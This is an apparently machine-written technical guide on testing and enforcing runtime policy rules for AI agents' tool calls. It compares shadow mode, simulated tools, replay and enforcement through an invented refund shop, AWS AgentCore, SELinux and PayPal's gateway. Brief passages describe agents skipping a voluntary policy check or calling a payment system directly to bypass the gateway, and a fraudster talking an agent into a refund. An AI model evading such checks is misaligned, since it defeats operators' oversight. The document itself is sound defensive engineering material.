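# Dry runs and enforcement in the governance of AI agents' actions: what each shows and how to move from one to the other

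## What a dry run does and what enforcement does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides, step by step, how to carry out a task given in ordinary language. It acts through other programs, for example to look up an order, issue a refund, delete a file or send an email. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) stress in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the model settles the actions, their order and their number only while it runs, so the same agent may act differently each time it does the same task. No inspection beforehand can therefore list everything it will do. One answer is to have a program compare every proposed action with written rules before it is carried out, and allow it, refuse it or pass it to a person.

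When a check on an agent's action is enforced, its result decides whether the action happens. In a dry run, either the result doesn't affect the action or the action has no real effect, and the organisation records what its rules would have done. The usual reason to start with a dry run is that enforcing a badly written rule can cause harm, for instance by blocking refunds that customers are owed.

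### One refund, from proposal to execution

The running example is an invented online shop. Its support agent handles 10,000 sessions a week, where a session is one customer's entire conversation. In those sessions the agent makes 40,000 requests to outside programs, and 2,000 of them are refunds. The managers are considering a rule, called the candidate rule here, that would deny any refund above $500 without a recorded approval. They don't know how many of the 2,000 weekly refunds the rule would stop, or how many of those the shop should have paid.

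A customer writes that order 17 arrived broken and asks for the $620 back. The agent looks up the order, checks the price and delivery date, and proposes a refund. The proposal is a *tool call*, a structured request to an outside program. At this point it is only a line of text, "refund order 17, $620", and no money has moved. A gateway, the program that carries calls from the agent to its tools, holds the call and passes it to the *policy engine*, which checks it against the written rules. Refunds above $500 need an approval, and this one has none, so the engine returns a *verdict* of deny (the other possible verdicts are allow and require approval). The gateway drops the call before it reaches the payment provider, and the agent gets a message that the refund was denied under the shop's policy. The customer is still waiting, and the agent's next step depends on the language model.

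If the verdict had been allow, the gateway would have forwarded the call and the payment provider would have sent $620 to the customer's card. That payment is a *side effect*, a lasting change that a call makes outside the agent, and it usually comes with others. The provider may charge a fee, the shop's ledger gains an entry, an automatic email goes out, and the call uses up part of a quota. If a dry run suppresses the payment but not the email, the customer still receives a message saying that money is on its way.

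The candidate rule depends on the *trajectory*, which is the whole sequence of the agent's steps and the results it receives in a session. The documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives a simpler sample rule, under which an agent named "refund-agent" may process refunds only below $500. The engine can apply that rule by reading only the call. The approval that the candidate rule requires is recorded in an earlier step of the session or in another database, and an engine without access to it will deny refunds that a supervisor has already approved. Kaptein and colleagues give an example similar to the shop's rule, in which an external action by a high-risk agent counts as a violation if no human approval appears among the steps so far.

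### Three arrangements under one name

Computing the verdict is separate from acting on it, so the engine can return "deny" for the $620 refund and the gateway can still forward the call. Under *enforcement*, also called production mode, the verdict determines whether the call executes. The engine in AWS's *API PolicyEngine*, for example, intercepts an agent's tool calls before the tools run, and its operator chooses between a log-only mode for testing and an enforce mode for production.

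People use "dry run" more loosely, for three arrangements that have little in common except that none involves enforcement on real actions.

In *shadow mode*, the customers, calls and money are real. The engine evaluates each call against the candidate rule and logs the verdict, but the gateway does not act on it. The $620 goes out, the engine logs a *would-be denial*, and the agent continues without any sign that a rule would have stopped it.

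With *simulated actions*, the agent works as usual, but its refund call goes to a stand-in for the payment system, which returns a result and moves no money. The stand-in may be a stub (a few lines of code with a canned answer), a copy of the real system or a language model that writes plausible replies. Because nothing real is at stake, the gateway can apply the verdict here, and the shop can watch what the agent does after a refusal. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a control layer for robots in simulation, over 1,000 randomised trials, and the layer intercepted and blocked 96.2% of the unauthorised actions. How well that result carries over to a physical robot depends on how closely the simulation resembles one.

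*Replay* uses recordings of finished sessions. The shop runs the candidate rule on last week's 40,000 recorded calls, without a live agent or a customer. It can also feed the recorded sessions to a newer language model. In the recording, however, the $620 refund went through, and the rest of the conversation follows from that. Running the rule on it shows that the rule would deny the refund, but not what the agent would have done next.

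| Arrangement | Does the real action execute? | Is the verdict applied? | Does the agent see the verdict? | What can go wrong during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Yes, as it would without the candidate rule | No, it only goes into a log | No | Harmful actions take effect; the extra check may delay or break live calls |
| Simulated actions | No, a stand-in supplies the result | It can be | Yes, if the gateway applies it | A call slips past the stand-in and reaches the real system |
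| Replay | No, the session is over | No | No | Someone replays the calls themselves against live tools and pays the refunds twice; the records expose customer data |
| Enforcement | Only if the verdict allows it, or a person approves it | Yes | Yes, as a refusal or a delay | Legitimate refunds fail; violations that the rule does not cover still go through |

Shadow mode prevents nothing, which makes it the most dangerous mode to misunderstand. If a fraudster talks the agent into a $620 refund, the shop loses the money, and shadow mode only logs the refund. SELinux, a security extension for Linux, has a comparable setting called permissive mode. Red Hat's *Denials for Permissive Domains* shows the log records from permissive mode and from enforcement when a web server tries to reach a file that the policy puts off limits. Both logs contain a denial followed by a record of the attempt, which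 is marked "success=no" under enforcement and "success=yes" in permissive mode. Anyone who reads only the denials will think that permissive mode blocked the access.

How much risk this adds depends on whether the shop's existing rules stay enforced. If they do, and only the candidate rule runs in shadow, the shop is no more exposed than before. If an engineer switches the entire engine to logging to try out one rule, the older rules stop being enforced too. Red Hat's *SELinux States and Modes* advises against putting a whole production machine in permissive mode.

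The word "production" adds to the confusion. Shadow mode runs on production traffic, meaning real customers' requests, but it is not production mode. "The policy is live in production" may be true of a rule that has never stopped a refund. It helps to ask whether the gateway acts on the verdicts.

### Checking before the action and after it

A policy engine can check an action before or after it executes, and Kaptein and colleagues call this choice the most consequential decision in building one. In their *prospective mode*, the engine intercepts each proposed action, evaluates the rules and intervenes if necessary before the call goes out. In *retrospective mode*, it receives logs of completed steps. It can then raise an alarm, support an audit or help improve the rules, but it cannot stop an action such as a refund, because the money has already left the account.

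They define a policy as a function π(A, P, s, Σ), where A is the agent's identity, P the path (the steps completed so far), s the proposed action and Σ a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. Its value is the probability that executing s would violate the policy. For the shop's candidate rule, the value is 1 if s is a refund above $500 with no approval on record, and 0 otherwise. The result of s is not an input because s has not been executed yet. An engine that checks afterwards can also use the result, such as whether the payment went through or bounced, but it can no longer prevent the action.

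Sometimes an organisation can only check an agent's actions after they happen. A company that rents an agent from an outside supplier may get logs but no means of interception. Kaptein and colleagues accept retrospective checking as a fallback in such cases, but point out that it cannot satisfy a regulation that requires prevention. Research on rule-bound software agents made a similar distinction well before language models. Qin and colleagues trace it to work that separates *regimentation*, blocking a forbidden action before it occurs, from *sanctioning*, penalising it afterwards.

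Preventing an action requires checking it beforehand, but the check alone is not enough. An engine in shadow mode may compute its verdict before the refund executes, but the refund executes anyway. To prevent it, the gateway must also apply the verdict, and the agent must have no other way to reach the payment system. Kaptein and colleagues treat that last condition as an unproved assumption about the surrounding system, since an agent that can write and run code might call the payment system directly. They also distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent chooses to call the engine and may skip the call, from compliance that the architecture forces. In their reference system, built by the company Kyvvu, agents call the engine before each step and wait for its decision. Whether that counts as forced depends on whether the integration lets the agent skip the call.

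The distinction also affects how much work remains before enforcement. A team that already runs its engine in shadow mode, in the path of live calls, may need to change just one setting, while a team that has only replayed old logs has tested its rule but still has to build the part that intercepts calls.

Kaptein and colleagues recommend starting in "flag-only mode", which computes and logs the scores without acting on them, even for an engine that could block calls from the first day. The shop should then compare the results with a representative sample of sessions before it enables enforcement. One reason is that a rule can make two kinds of error. It can refuse a legitimate call (a *false denial*) or allow a call that it should have stopped (a *missed violation*). Even a large sample would show neither error if it contained no large refunds.

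Their other reason is that several low scores can combine into a high one. The engine merges the scores of n policies into one, v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ), which is meant as the probability that the action violates at least one of them. If ten policies each return 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. An engine that blocks everything above 0.5 would block that action, although none of the ten policies would have blocked it alone. This can't happen in a shop whose rules return only 0 or 1, because the combined score is 1 if any rule returns 1 and 0 otherwise. Kaptein and colleagues expect most practical rules to be of that kind. For the refund rule, then, the case for flagging first rests mainly on the risk of false denials. That case is only an argument, since the paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its three authors list an affiliation with Kyvvu.

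### Older security tools

The advice is older than AI agents. *Meeting Critical Security Objectives with Security-Enhanced Linux*, by Loscocco and Smalley, explains that in SELinux one component of the system's core makes the security decisions and the rest of the core enforces them without access to the details of the policy. This design makes it easy to keep the decisions and suspend the enforcement, as in permissive mode, which the Linux kernel's help text describes as "log everything, deny nothing". For machines on which SELinux was previously off, Red Hat's *Permanent Changes in SELinux States and Modes* recommends starting in permissive mode, restarting, checking the log for denials and switching to enforcement if there are none. At first an administrator had to make the whole machine permissive to test a policy for one program. Red Hat's *Permissive Domains* describes a later feature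 that relaxes enforcement for a single process and leaves it on for the others. Content Security Policy, a set of rules by which a website restricts what its pages may load and run in a browser, has a similar report-only mode, which Mozilla's draft mentioned in July 2009. In W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2021), each policy is labelled "enforce" or "report", and developers can deploy a report-only policy based on their best guess, watch the violation reports and enforce the policy once they have confidence in it. The SELinux manual that Debian distributes warns that permissive mode may produce a different set of denials from enforcing mode, in part because enforcement stops an operation that permissive mode would have let continue.

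## Running the policy on live actions without enforcing it

In shadow mode, the policy engine produces two verdicts for every call. The gateway first collects the amount, the agent's identity and any approval on record for the rules to use. The engine then evaluates the call under the existing rules, and again with the candidate included. The gateway logs both verdicts and acts on the first. For the $620 refund on order 17, the first verdict is allow and the second is deny. A call on which the two verdicts differ is a *decision flip*.

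Both evaluations should use the same inputs. If the second runs a minute later, a supervisor may have recorded an approval in the meantime, and the log will show agreement between evaluations that would have disagreed on the same inputs.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, has this arrangement built in. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the rules sit outside the agent's code, so a compliance team can change them without modifying the agent. Teams write the rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, or in plain English, which the service converts to Cedar.

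A Cedar rule either permits or forbids a kind of request. AWS's engine denies any request that no rule permits (*default-deny*), and a single matching forbid overrides any number of permits (*forbid-wins*). The shop's candidate rule is a forbid, so it restricts something only if another rule already permits refunds. If the shop enforced the candidate rule alone, the engine would block all 40,000 calls a week, including the order lookups.

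### Two settings called LOG_ONLY

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings: the policy engine's connection to a gateway can be ENFORCE or LOG_ONLY, and each policy in the engine can be ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. A policy can block a call only if it is ACTIVE and the connection is set to ENFORCE. If the connection is set to LOG_ONLY, the gateway ignores the engine's decisions, so even an ACTIVE policy blocks nothing. Default-deny also stops applying, so calls that no policy permits go through.

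The shop should therefore test the refund rule by leaving the engine on ENFORCE and setting only the new policy to LOG_ONLY. Setting the whole engine to LOG_ONLY suits a first rollout, when there are no enforced rules to turn off.

The settings are easy to misread. In AWS's sample list of policies, a violence filter has the status ACTIVE, but its enforcement mode, a separate field, is LOG_ONLY. Anyone who reads only the status will think the filter blocks violent content. Even a policy whose enforcement mode is ACTIVE may block nothing, because the engine has its own setting in the gateway's configuration.

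Products also differ in which mode setting takes precedence. AI Agent Assembly's *Sandbox / Dry-Run Mode* documents an open-source gateway in which a setting for one agent overrides the policy's, which overrides the server's. A developer can therefore register an agent in "observe" mode, the project's name for shadow mode, while the policy document still reads "enforce". In observe mode, the gateway doesn't apply the policy's verdict. For example, when a rule would strip passwords from a message, the gateway logs the match and forwards the message with the passwords in it. The project compares observe mode to rolling back a database transaction, but the gateway doesn't undo the agent's action.

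### When zero flips means no new denials

AgentCore keeps two counts for each log-only policy. *LogOnlyMatches* counts the requests on which the policy fired, and *LogOnlyDecisionFlips* counts the requests on which promoting the policy (setting it to ACTIVE) would have changed the decision. AWS calls the second count the key signal for promotion and states that a sustained zero means "promoting the policy will not block current traffic".

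The statement is sound for calls the engine has already evaluated in full. If none of last week's 40,000 decisions would have changed, the agent would have received the same answers under enforcement, so the week would have gone the same way. The statement needs more support if "current traffic" means next week's calls.

Log-only results predict the effect of enforcement only if next week's traffic resembles last week's. A shop whose most expensive product costs $450 will see no flips from a rule about refunds above $500 until it starts selling one for $700. The evaluation also has to be complete. AgentCore emits a third metric, *LogOnlyEvalIncomplete*, when it evaluates only some of the log-only policies, and AWS recommends an alarm if this keeps happening. If it happened on 1% of the shop's calls, up to 400 flips a week could be missed even when the reported count is zero.

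The promoted rule must also be the one the team tested. AWS's own example breaks this condition by running a content filter in LOG_ONLY with a threshold of 0.7, then lowering the threshold to 0.65 in the same command that makes the filter active. Choosing a threshold from logged scores is reasonable, but the flip count for 0.7 excludes requests that scored between the two values. A second short run at 0.65 would count such requests.

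A zero may also come from a rule that never fires, for example because its author misspelled the name of the refund tool. Promoting such a rule will block nothing. The match count helps identify these rules. If a rule has 90 matches and no flips, other rules already deny those 90 requests, but a rule with no matches at all is worth checking.

The most easily overlooked condition is that the active policies stay the same. AgentCore tests each log-only policy against the active policies, without the other log-only policies. Suppose the shop's agent tries to issue store credit 300 times a week. No active policy permits this, so the engine denies all 300 requests by default. The managers test two candidate policies in LOG_ONLY. One permits all store credit. The other forbids it for accounts less than a month old, and matches 120 of the 300 requests.

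The permit shows 300 flips, all from deny to allow. The forbid matches 120 requests but shows 0 flips, because the engine already denies those requests. After the managers promote the permit, the unedited forbid shows 120 flips on the same traffic.

A manager who deleted the forbid, thinking its earlier count of zero meant it was useless, would have let 120 credits through to new accounts. The order of promotion matters for the same reason. If the forbid is enforced first, nothing changes at that step, and the permit's count drops to 180, the number of requests the two rules together will newly allow. If the permit is enforced first, all 300 go through until the forbid is enforced too. Adding the original counts, 300 and 0, gives the wrong total for the pair. A flip can also turn a denial into an approval, as it does here, so a team should record the direction of each one.

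Replacing a broad permit with a narrower one causes a related problem, because the new permit's flip count misses the resulting denials. Say the shop has a rule that permits all refunds and wants to replace it with one that permits only refunds below $500. In LOG_ONLY, the new permit never flips a decision because the old one already allows everything it covers. The denials start when someone removes the old permit. To count them beforehand, the shop can write the change as a forbid on refunds of $500 or more and run that in LOG_ONLY instead.

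### Rules that depend on earlier calls

As InfoQ (2026) explains, Cedar evaluates each request without regard to what happened before. Many useful rules, such as a requirement to get approval first or a limit on a running total, depend on earlier events. AWS added a second language, Dogwood, for rules that use the history of an agent's calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* confirms that these rules can also run in LOG_ONLY mode.

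A shadow run can still test a rule that depends on past events if the rule's verdicts don't change those events. The shop's rule about approvals is an example, because denying a refund doesn't delete an approval. A spending cap is harder to test, because each denial, if enforced, would change the total that the next verdict depends on.

Suppose a rule denies any refund that would push a shop's total for the day above $2,000, and five refunds arrive, of $900, $800, $600, $300 and $250. In shadow mode the shop pays all five, and the simplest shadow counter includes them all in the total, while the counter under enforcement leaves out the refunds that the rule denied.

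| Refund | Total including it, if the shop pays everything | Shadow verdict | Total including it, if denied refunds stay out | Verdict under enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | $900 | allow | $900 | allow |
| $800 | $1,700 | allow | $1,700 | allow |
| $600 | $2,300 | deny | $2,300 | deny |
| $300 | $2,600 | deny | $2,000 | allow |
| $250 | $2,850 | deny | $2,250 | deny |

The shadow run flags three refunds totaling $1,150, but enforcement would deny only two, totaling $850. The $300 refund is a false alarm because enforcement would already have denied the $600 refund, leaving exactly $300 under the cap.

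The remedy is to keep a separate counter for the candidate rule that leaves out every refund the rule would have denied. This counter reproduces the right-hand side of the table even though all the refunds are paid, but only if the agent would behave the same way after a refusal. If the agent responded to the denial of the $600 refund by proposing two refunds of $300, the sequence of calls would be different, and no counter could reconstruct it because the agent never made those calls.

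The two totals are identical up to the first would-be denial. So if the dry run of a cap logs no would-be denials, enforcement would have denied nothing on those days either, provided that the counter starts from the same total as it would under enforcement. Only would-be denials after the first can be wrong. Predictions for next week are less certain than for a rule that has no memory, because the result also depends on the order in which actions arrive. If the same five refunds arrive from smallest to largest, the first four add up to $1,950 and the rule denies only the $900 refund.

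AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a sample rule that sets a cap in AgentCore. The rule adds up the transfers that an agent has requested in the last five minutes, including the current one, and forbids a transfer that brings the total to $3,000 or more. The sum leaves out denied calls, which AgentCore records as "error" events. In LOG_ONLY, a transfer that the rule would deny still goes through, so it would presumably enter the history as an ordinary request and inflate the sum, as happens with the simple counter in the table. *Temporal policies* doesn't specify whether AgentCore records such a transfer as a request or an error. An operator can find out by sending the example's first four refunds to a test account and checking whether the engine flags the $300 refund. The sample rule covers only one session, so it does not add up refunds across customers.

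A candidate without memory can still give a misleading count if an active rule has memory. Suppose an active rule permits a refund only after a completed order lookup, and the candidate would deny 50 lookups. The shadow run shows 50 flips. Under enforcement, AWS would record those lookups as errors, so the active rule's condition would not be met and the engine would also deny the 50 refunds that depend on those lookups.

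### Trying a draft rule on spending already recorded

PayPal handles totals differently. Its developers and applications reach language models from several vendors through one gateway, which the company built on Envoy, an open-source proxy. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The gateway controls which models a person may use and how much they may spend. A companion system governs tools, so the budget rules apply to model calls and not to actions such as refunds.

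The gateway keeps a running counter of spending for each user, each model and each day, week or month, whether or not any rule needs it. A budget rule is only a calculation on those counters. For a user u, the gateway computes

utilisation = (sum of u's spending on the models that the rule covers, in the current period) ÷ (the rule's limit)

and a rule with a blocking action stops further requests for those models once the result reaches 1, unless an exemption or an approved override applies. If a developer has spent $300 on one model and $250 on another this month, a draft rule that caps the two at $500 gives 550 ÷ 500, or 1.1. An administrator who drafts the rule on the 20th can see at once that it would block this developer, without waiting for new traffic.

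The result shows whom the rule would block now. It doesn't show how many requests the rule would have blocked since the 1st, because under enforcement the developer would have had to stop near $500. The current position is often more useful for deciding whether to switch the rule on. If an administrator enables a rule while enforcement is on, it applies to the whole period to date and can block people immediately. PayPal therefore puts new controls through shadow mode or a pilot first. A pilot covers a limited group of users and has its own switch, which can be set to off, shadow or authoritative.

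In AgentCore, by contrast, adding or updating a rule that reads history ends the open sessions, and new sessions start with no history. A cap introduced in the middle of a period therefore counts from zero in AgentCore and from the amount already spent in PayPal's gateway, so the first hours of enforcement will look very different in the two systems.

Sasidharan and colleagues report that the gateway serves more than 12,000 developers and handles millions of requests a day, which is good evidence that a large company can run this arrangement. They evaluated its speed and operation but did not measure how many bad rules the shadow runs caught.

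### Side effects of the evaluation

Evaluating a rule can have side effects even when the gateway doesn't enforce the verdict. AWS describes the core guarantee of log-only policies in AgentCore as never affecting a decision. But AWS also documents that adding or updating a rule with memory invalidates the engine's open sessions, so the next request in each one fails with an error. Once an engine contains such a rule, any request without a session ID also fails. The documentation makes no exception for rules in LOG_ONLY, so the shop could apparently break live conversations just by adding a rule to observe. It should first make sure that every caller sends a session ID and can start a new session after an error, and then add the rule when traffic is low.

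A shadow run should also suppress tickets, alerts and emails. A verdict of "require approval" normally opens a ticket for a supervisor, but in shadow mode the shop has already paid the refund, and a supervisor who reviews such tickets may learn to approve them without checking. The shadow run should log the verdict instead. Suppressing a notice can cause a further problem if the system sends it only once. PayPal's gateway, for example, sends one email each time a user crosses a limit. If the shadow run of a similar system suppresses the email but marks it as sent, the user may get no warning when enforcement starts later in the same month.

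PayPal's general solution is to separate deciding from acting. The gateway gathers the inputs, a policy program returns a decision without changing anything, and the gateway then updates counters, records pauses and queues emails. A shadow run can therefore stop after the decision, or perform only the effects it needs. An administrator can also preview a proposed rule with a "what-if" query that doesn't change the live state. But PayPal lets users see their utilisation in shadow mode, and someone who sees they are at 95% of a limit may cut back, so PayPal's shadow traffic probably differs a little from traffic without the rule.

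Shared counters are more dangerous because they can cause real denials. If the active rules limit the agent to 100 refund checks an hour and each shadow evaluation uses up one of them, customers get refused because of a rule that is not in force. The candidate should have read-only access to shared counters and write only to its own. It also should not mark a one-time approval as used.

Evaluation also takes time. AgentCore evaluates all policies, including those in LOG_ONLY, before it returns the tool's response to the caller, so a slow candidate can delay every call. Sasidharan and colleagues found that PayPal's gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds before a request reached the model, and no more than about 11 milliseconds for 99% of requests, at up to roughly 2,260 requests a second. That benchmark covered the core path with a simulated model service, so a demanding policy could add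 more. AI Agent Assembly claims "no measurable difference" in performance from observe mode, but it publishes no figures, and its explanation compares observing with enforcing, not with running no check. A team can limit the delay by setting a deadline, after which the gateway forwards the call and logs the evaluation as incomplete. The team can also save a copy of the inputs and evaluate the candidate afterwards.

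Some checks cost money as well. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced checks for harmful content and exposed personal data, charged by the number of policy evaluations. When a check calls a model, the organisation pays for it whether or not the gateway uses the verdict. Checking all 40,000 of the shop's weekly calls takes twenty times as many evaluations as checking the 2,000 refunds, so the shop should limit a candidate about refunds to the refund tool.

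Finally, the evaluation can fail. When PayPal's gateway hits an error while evaluating a spending rule, it denies the request if the rule is enforced but only logs the error if the rule is in shadow mode. A team whose system works this way should count errors during the dry run as would-be denials. If the service that makes the decisions is down, PayPal's gateway rejects the request even if every budget is still in shadow mode.

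### What to record for each call

Weeks after the run, someone will want to know why the rule flagged a particular refund and whether a corrected version would also have flagged it. The table lists the fields needed to answer both questions, with their values for order 17.

| Field | Entry for order 17 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Call, session and time | third call of the session, 14:02 | Joins the row to the rest of the conversation |
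| Inputs | refund tool, $620, support agent, no approval on record | Lets the team evaluate a corrected rule on the same facts |
| Policy version | revision 4 of the candidate, revision 31 of the active rules | Shows which texts produced the verdicts |
| Mode | engine enforcing, candidate log-only | Separates would-be denials from real ones |
| Matched rule | refund above $500 without approval | Identifies the rule to correct |
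| Verdict in force | allow | First half of the comparison |
| Candidate verdict | deny | Second half; here, a flip from allow to deny |
| Evaluation status | complete | Distinguishes "allow" from "no answer" |
| Outcome | $620 paid | Confirms what the gateway and the payment provider did |

The logged inputs must include any values the engine looked up, such as the approval status or the day's running total, as they were at that moment, because a supervisor may have approved the refund by the time anyone reads the log.

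The version has to be the one the engine used, which may differ from the latest one saved. PayPal's servers check regularly for a new bundle of rules and load it while they run. If loading fails, they keep the last good revision. The management interface therefore shows the saved and enforced revisions separately. Otherwise, an engineer might correct a rule, miss the failed update, and spend hours reading verdicts based on the old rule. AgentCore applies changes within a few seconds, so calls made just after an edit may be evaluated under either version.

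Every log row should record the mode because calls are at different stages when the operator switches modes. In AI Agent Assembly, an action that has already been checked when the operator turns on enforcement is still handled in observe mode, and blocking starts with the next check. So for a short time after the switch, a call with a verdict of deny may still execute.

A related mistake is to let the mode influence the verdict. Sasidharan and colleagues give a simplified spending rule that returns "block" only if enforcement is on. In shadow mode it always returns "do not block", and the only sign that a user is over the limit is the utilisation figure, which the gateway reports separately. A team that copied this pattern and logged only the decision would find no would-be denials, even if the rule was badly written. The engine should compute the verdict first, and the gateway should look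 up the mode afterwards.

The log should also include calls that the candidate policy would allow. AI Agent Assembly writes a shadow event only when the verdict is something other than allow. Those events are enough to review would-be denials, but reviewers need another log to count all calls and find violations that the rule missed.

Rows can also go missing. PayPal first sent its usage records through a queue in the gateway's memory, which silently lost records when it filled up, a server shut down or a client disconnected early. The company then moved the records to Envoy's access log, which includes even interrupted and rejected requests. In a shadow run, a lost row looks the same as a call without a flip. The shop can check for lost rows by comparing the number of rows with the number of calls that reached the gateway. If 40,000 calls came in and the log has 39,100 rows, the verdicts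 on 900 calls are unknown.

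## Simulating the actions so that nothing real changes

In shadow mode, the shop still pays every refund. That is acceptable when the shop is testing a new rule on an agent it already uses. It needs to simulate the actions when the agent itself is new, or when the managers want to see what the agent does after a refusal.

### Sorting the tools by what they change

The shop first has to decide which tools need a substitute. A read-only tool, such as the order lookup, only retrieves information. A reversible tool makes a change that the shop can undo, such as adding the tag "damaged" to an order. Refunds and emails are irreversible, because the shop can't take the money back without the customer's cooperation and can't unsend a message. A reversible change can also become irreversible once another person or program has seen it. The shop can cancel an order and restore it a minute later, but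 if the warehouse's program has already read the cancellation, the parcel may never go out.

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPECMEM*, sort tools for a different reason. Their system speeds up an agent by guessing its next tool call from similar past calls, and it can execute a guess before the model confirms it. It therefore has to distinguish calls like lookups, where a wrong guess wastes a little work, from calls like transfers, where a wrong guess moves money. Song and colleagues ask whether executing the call early could commit an unrecoverable effect that people outside can see. They reject the criterion of whether a call is *idempotent*, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further, because deleting a file is idempotent but the file is still gone.

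Each tool in SPECMEM has a flag that permits or forbids early execution. Song and colleagues compared this with a rule based on how closely a guessed call resembles a past one, and found that an outdated guess can resemble a past call as closely as a correct guess does. A dry run should therefore also sort tools by the harm they can do, however reliable the agent seems.

Their flag is too lenient for a dry run in one respect, because it permits calls whose effects someone can compensate for later. A refund that the shop recovers the next day has still appeared on the customer's bank statement. One flag per tool can also be too coarse. Song and colleagues mention a payment that is safe only if it carries a key that lets the provider recognise a repeat. Similarly, a shop's "update order" tool might add a note in one call and cancel the order in the next. The shop should therefore classify the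 tool by its most harmful use or check each call's arguments.

All this assumes that the labels are right, and the tool's author usually supplies them. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, relies on such labels. Before it saves a change, it may call *admission webhooks*, outside programs that check or alter the request. If a webhook's configuration declares that the webhook has no side effects, Kubernetes also calls it during dry runs. If the author has forgotten that the webhook sends an email, every dry run that calls it sends one.

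The shop can check a label by calling the tool on a test account and comparing everything the tool could affect before and after the call. Reading the tool's name and description isn't enough. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case in which an agent handling a checkout problem ran a helper command that looked routine but also wrote to a file controlling remote access to the machine.

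Even a correctly labelled read can have effects. AWS's *Testing your permissions* documents this for KMS, the company's service for managing encryption keys. A caller can mark a request as a dry run, but AWS still charges for it, counts it against the same quota as a real request and records it in the access log. If the shop's dry run replays a week's sessions against live data in an hour, its lookups arrive at 168 times their average rate and may use up the quota that real customers' sessions need. The access log will also show the agent opening the files of customers who didn't write in that day, which an auditor could mistake for a data leak. Giving the dry run its own quota and identity solves most of these problems.

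### The target system's own dry-run option

Some systems can simulate a call themselves. The caller adds a parameter to the real request or uses a separate command, and the system does part of the work but stops before changing anything. How much it does varies widely, as three examples from cloud computing show. EC2 is AWS's service for renting virtual machines, and Terraform is HashiCorp's tool for setting up infrastructure from a written description.

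| Option | What it checks | What the caller gets back | What can still differ in the real run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC2's DryRun | Whether the caller has permission | "DryRunOperation" or "UnauthorizedOperation" | Whether the operation itself succeeds |
| Kubernetes' server-side dry run | Permission, validity, admission checks and conflicts with other edits | The object as Kubernetes would have saved it | Generated names, IDs and addresses; whether the program then starts |
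| Terraform's plan | The written description against the current state of the system | A list of proposed changes | Anything that someone else changes before the plan is carried out |

AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2* recommends using DryRun to test whether a user has the right permissions, for example to shut down a particular machine. It also recommends waiting five minutes after a policy change before testing, because the new policy can take several minutes to reach every server and an earlier test may reflect the old one.

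The Kubernetes option is far more thorough, because it runs every stage except the final one, which stores the object. According to Knative, an add-on that runs web services on Kubernetes, a dry run starts no programs and contacts no external systems. An object can therefore pass every check in the dry run and still fail soon after it is stored.

HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that other changes to the system can make Terraform's final effect differ from the preview. To avoid this, an operator can save the plan to a file and have Terraform carry out that file later, so that a policy engine or a supervisor can check the same list of actions that Terraform will execute. The file stores any passwords or other secrets in the plan as readable text, so it needs the same protection as they do.

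These options are easy to get wrong when connecting them to an agent. In KMS, a dry-run call always fails, and "DryRunOperationException" means that the real call would have succeeded. An agent that sees an error may retry or apologise to the customer, so the gateway should translate the reply before the agent sees it. In Kubernetes, the `dryRun` parameter must be set to "All". *KEP-576*, the design document for the feature, specifies that an empty value keeps the normal behaviour, so a request ending in "?dryRun" makes the change for real.

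Some services accept many of the same commands as EC2 but don't support its DryRun option. OpenStack's *EC2 API* documents an open-source example. Before connecting an agent to an EC2-compatible service, a team should send a dry-run request to delete a disposable machine and check that the machine still exists.

A more basic difficulty is that dry runs in both EC2 and Kubernetes test the caller's real permission, so an agent can rehearse a deletion only if it is also allowed to perform it. If the dry-run parameter is missing, the call deletes the resource. The gateway should add the parameter to every call and reject any call that arrives without it, and the agent should have no control over the parameter.

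A system's own dry-run option is the best choice for single changes to infrastructure, since it runs the real checks and takes few resources. It works poorly for a whole session because it saves nothing between calls. If an agent rehearses creating a folder and then rehearses putting a file in it, the second call fails because the folder doesn't exist.

### Stubs and recorded responses

A stub for the refund tool might return "accepted" and a made-up reference number whenever it receives an order number and an amount. It can't move real money, it runs in milliseconds and it gives the same answer every time, so it suits tests of the policy and the gateway. The stub is all the shop needs to test whether a $620 refund without approval is denied, because a denied call never reaches the payment provider.

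The stub's weakness is that it keeps no record of earlier calls. It will accept a second or third refund of order 17, and the order lookup will still show the order as unrefunded. An agent that checks its own work may conclude that the refund failed and repeat it.

Recorded responses are more realistic, because the stand-in returns what the real tool once returned. They work only if the agent makes a call that was recorded, and a small change, such as looking up the delivery before the price, can lead to one that wasn't. An error is usually the safest response to such a call, because a plausible guess would hide the fact that no recording exists. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises StableToolBench, an earlier simulator based on recordings, for returning results for invalid calls that a real server would reject.

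In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) used recordings to build simulated tools, so that they could test agents on applications tied to personal accounts, such as Slack and Instagram, without touching anyone's real account. They set up test accounts, wrote valid calls by hand and had a language model produce faulty variants, with missing fields, wrong types, values out of range or arguments that contradict each other. They ran both against the live services and recorded the replies. A language model then wrote a Python program for each tool that reproduces the observed behaviour and keeps track of changes, so that a calendar entry created in one call exists in the next.

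The faulty calls are the most useful part of this for the shop. Wang and colleagues collected them because documentation often omits how a service handles errors, and a stub written from documentation has the same gaps. It probably won't reject a refund larger than the amount paid unless someone has seen the real system reject one. Someone must make real calls to record these errors, which is why the test accounts matter.

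### A copy of the system

The shop can also install a second order system with its own database and connect it to a test version of the payment service. The copy runs the same software, so it applies the same checks and records what the agent has done. The second refund of order 17 fails, and the next lookup shows the first refund.

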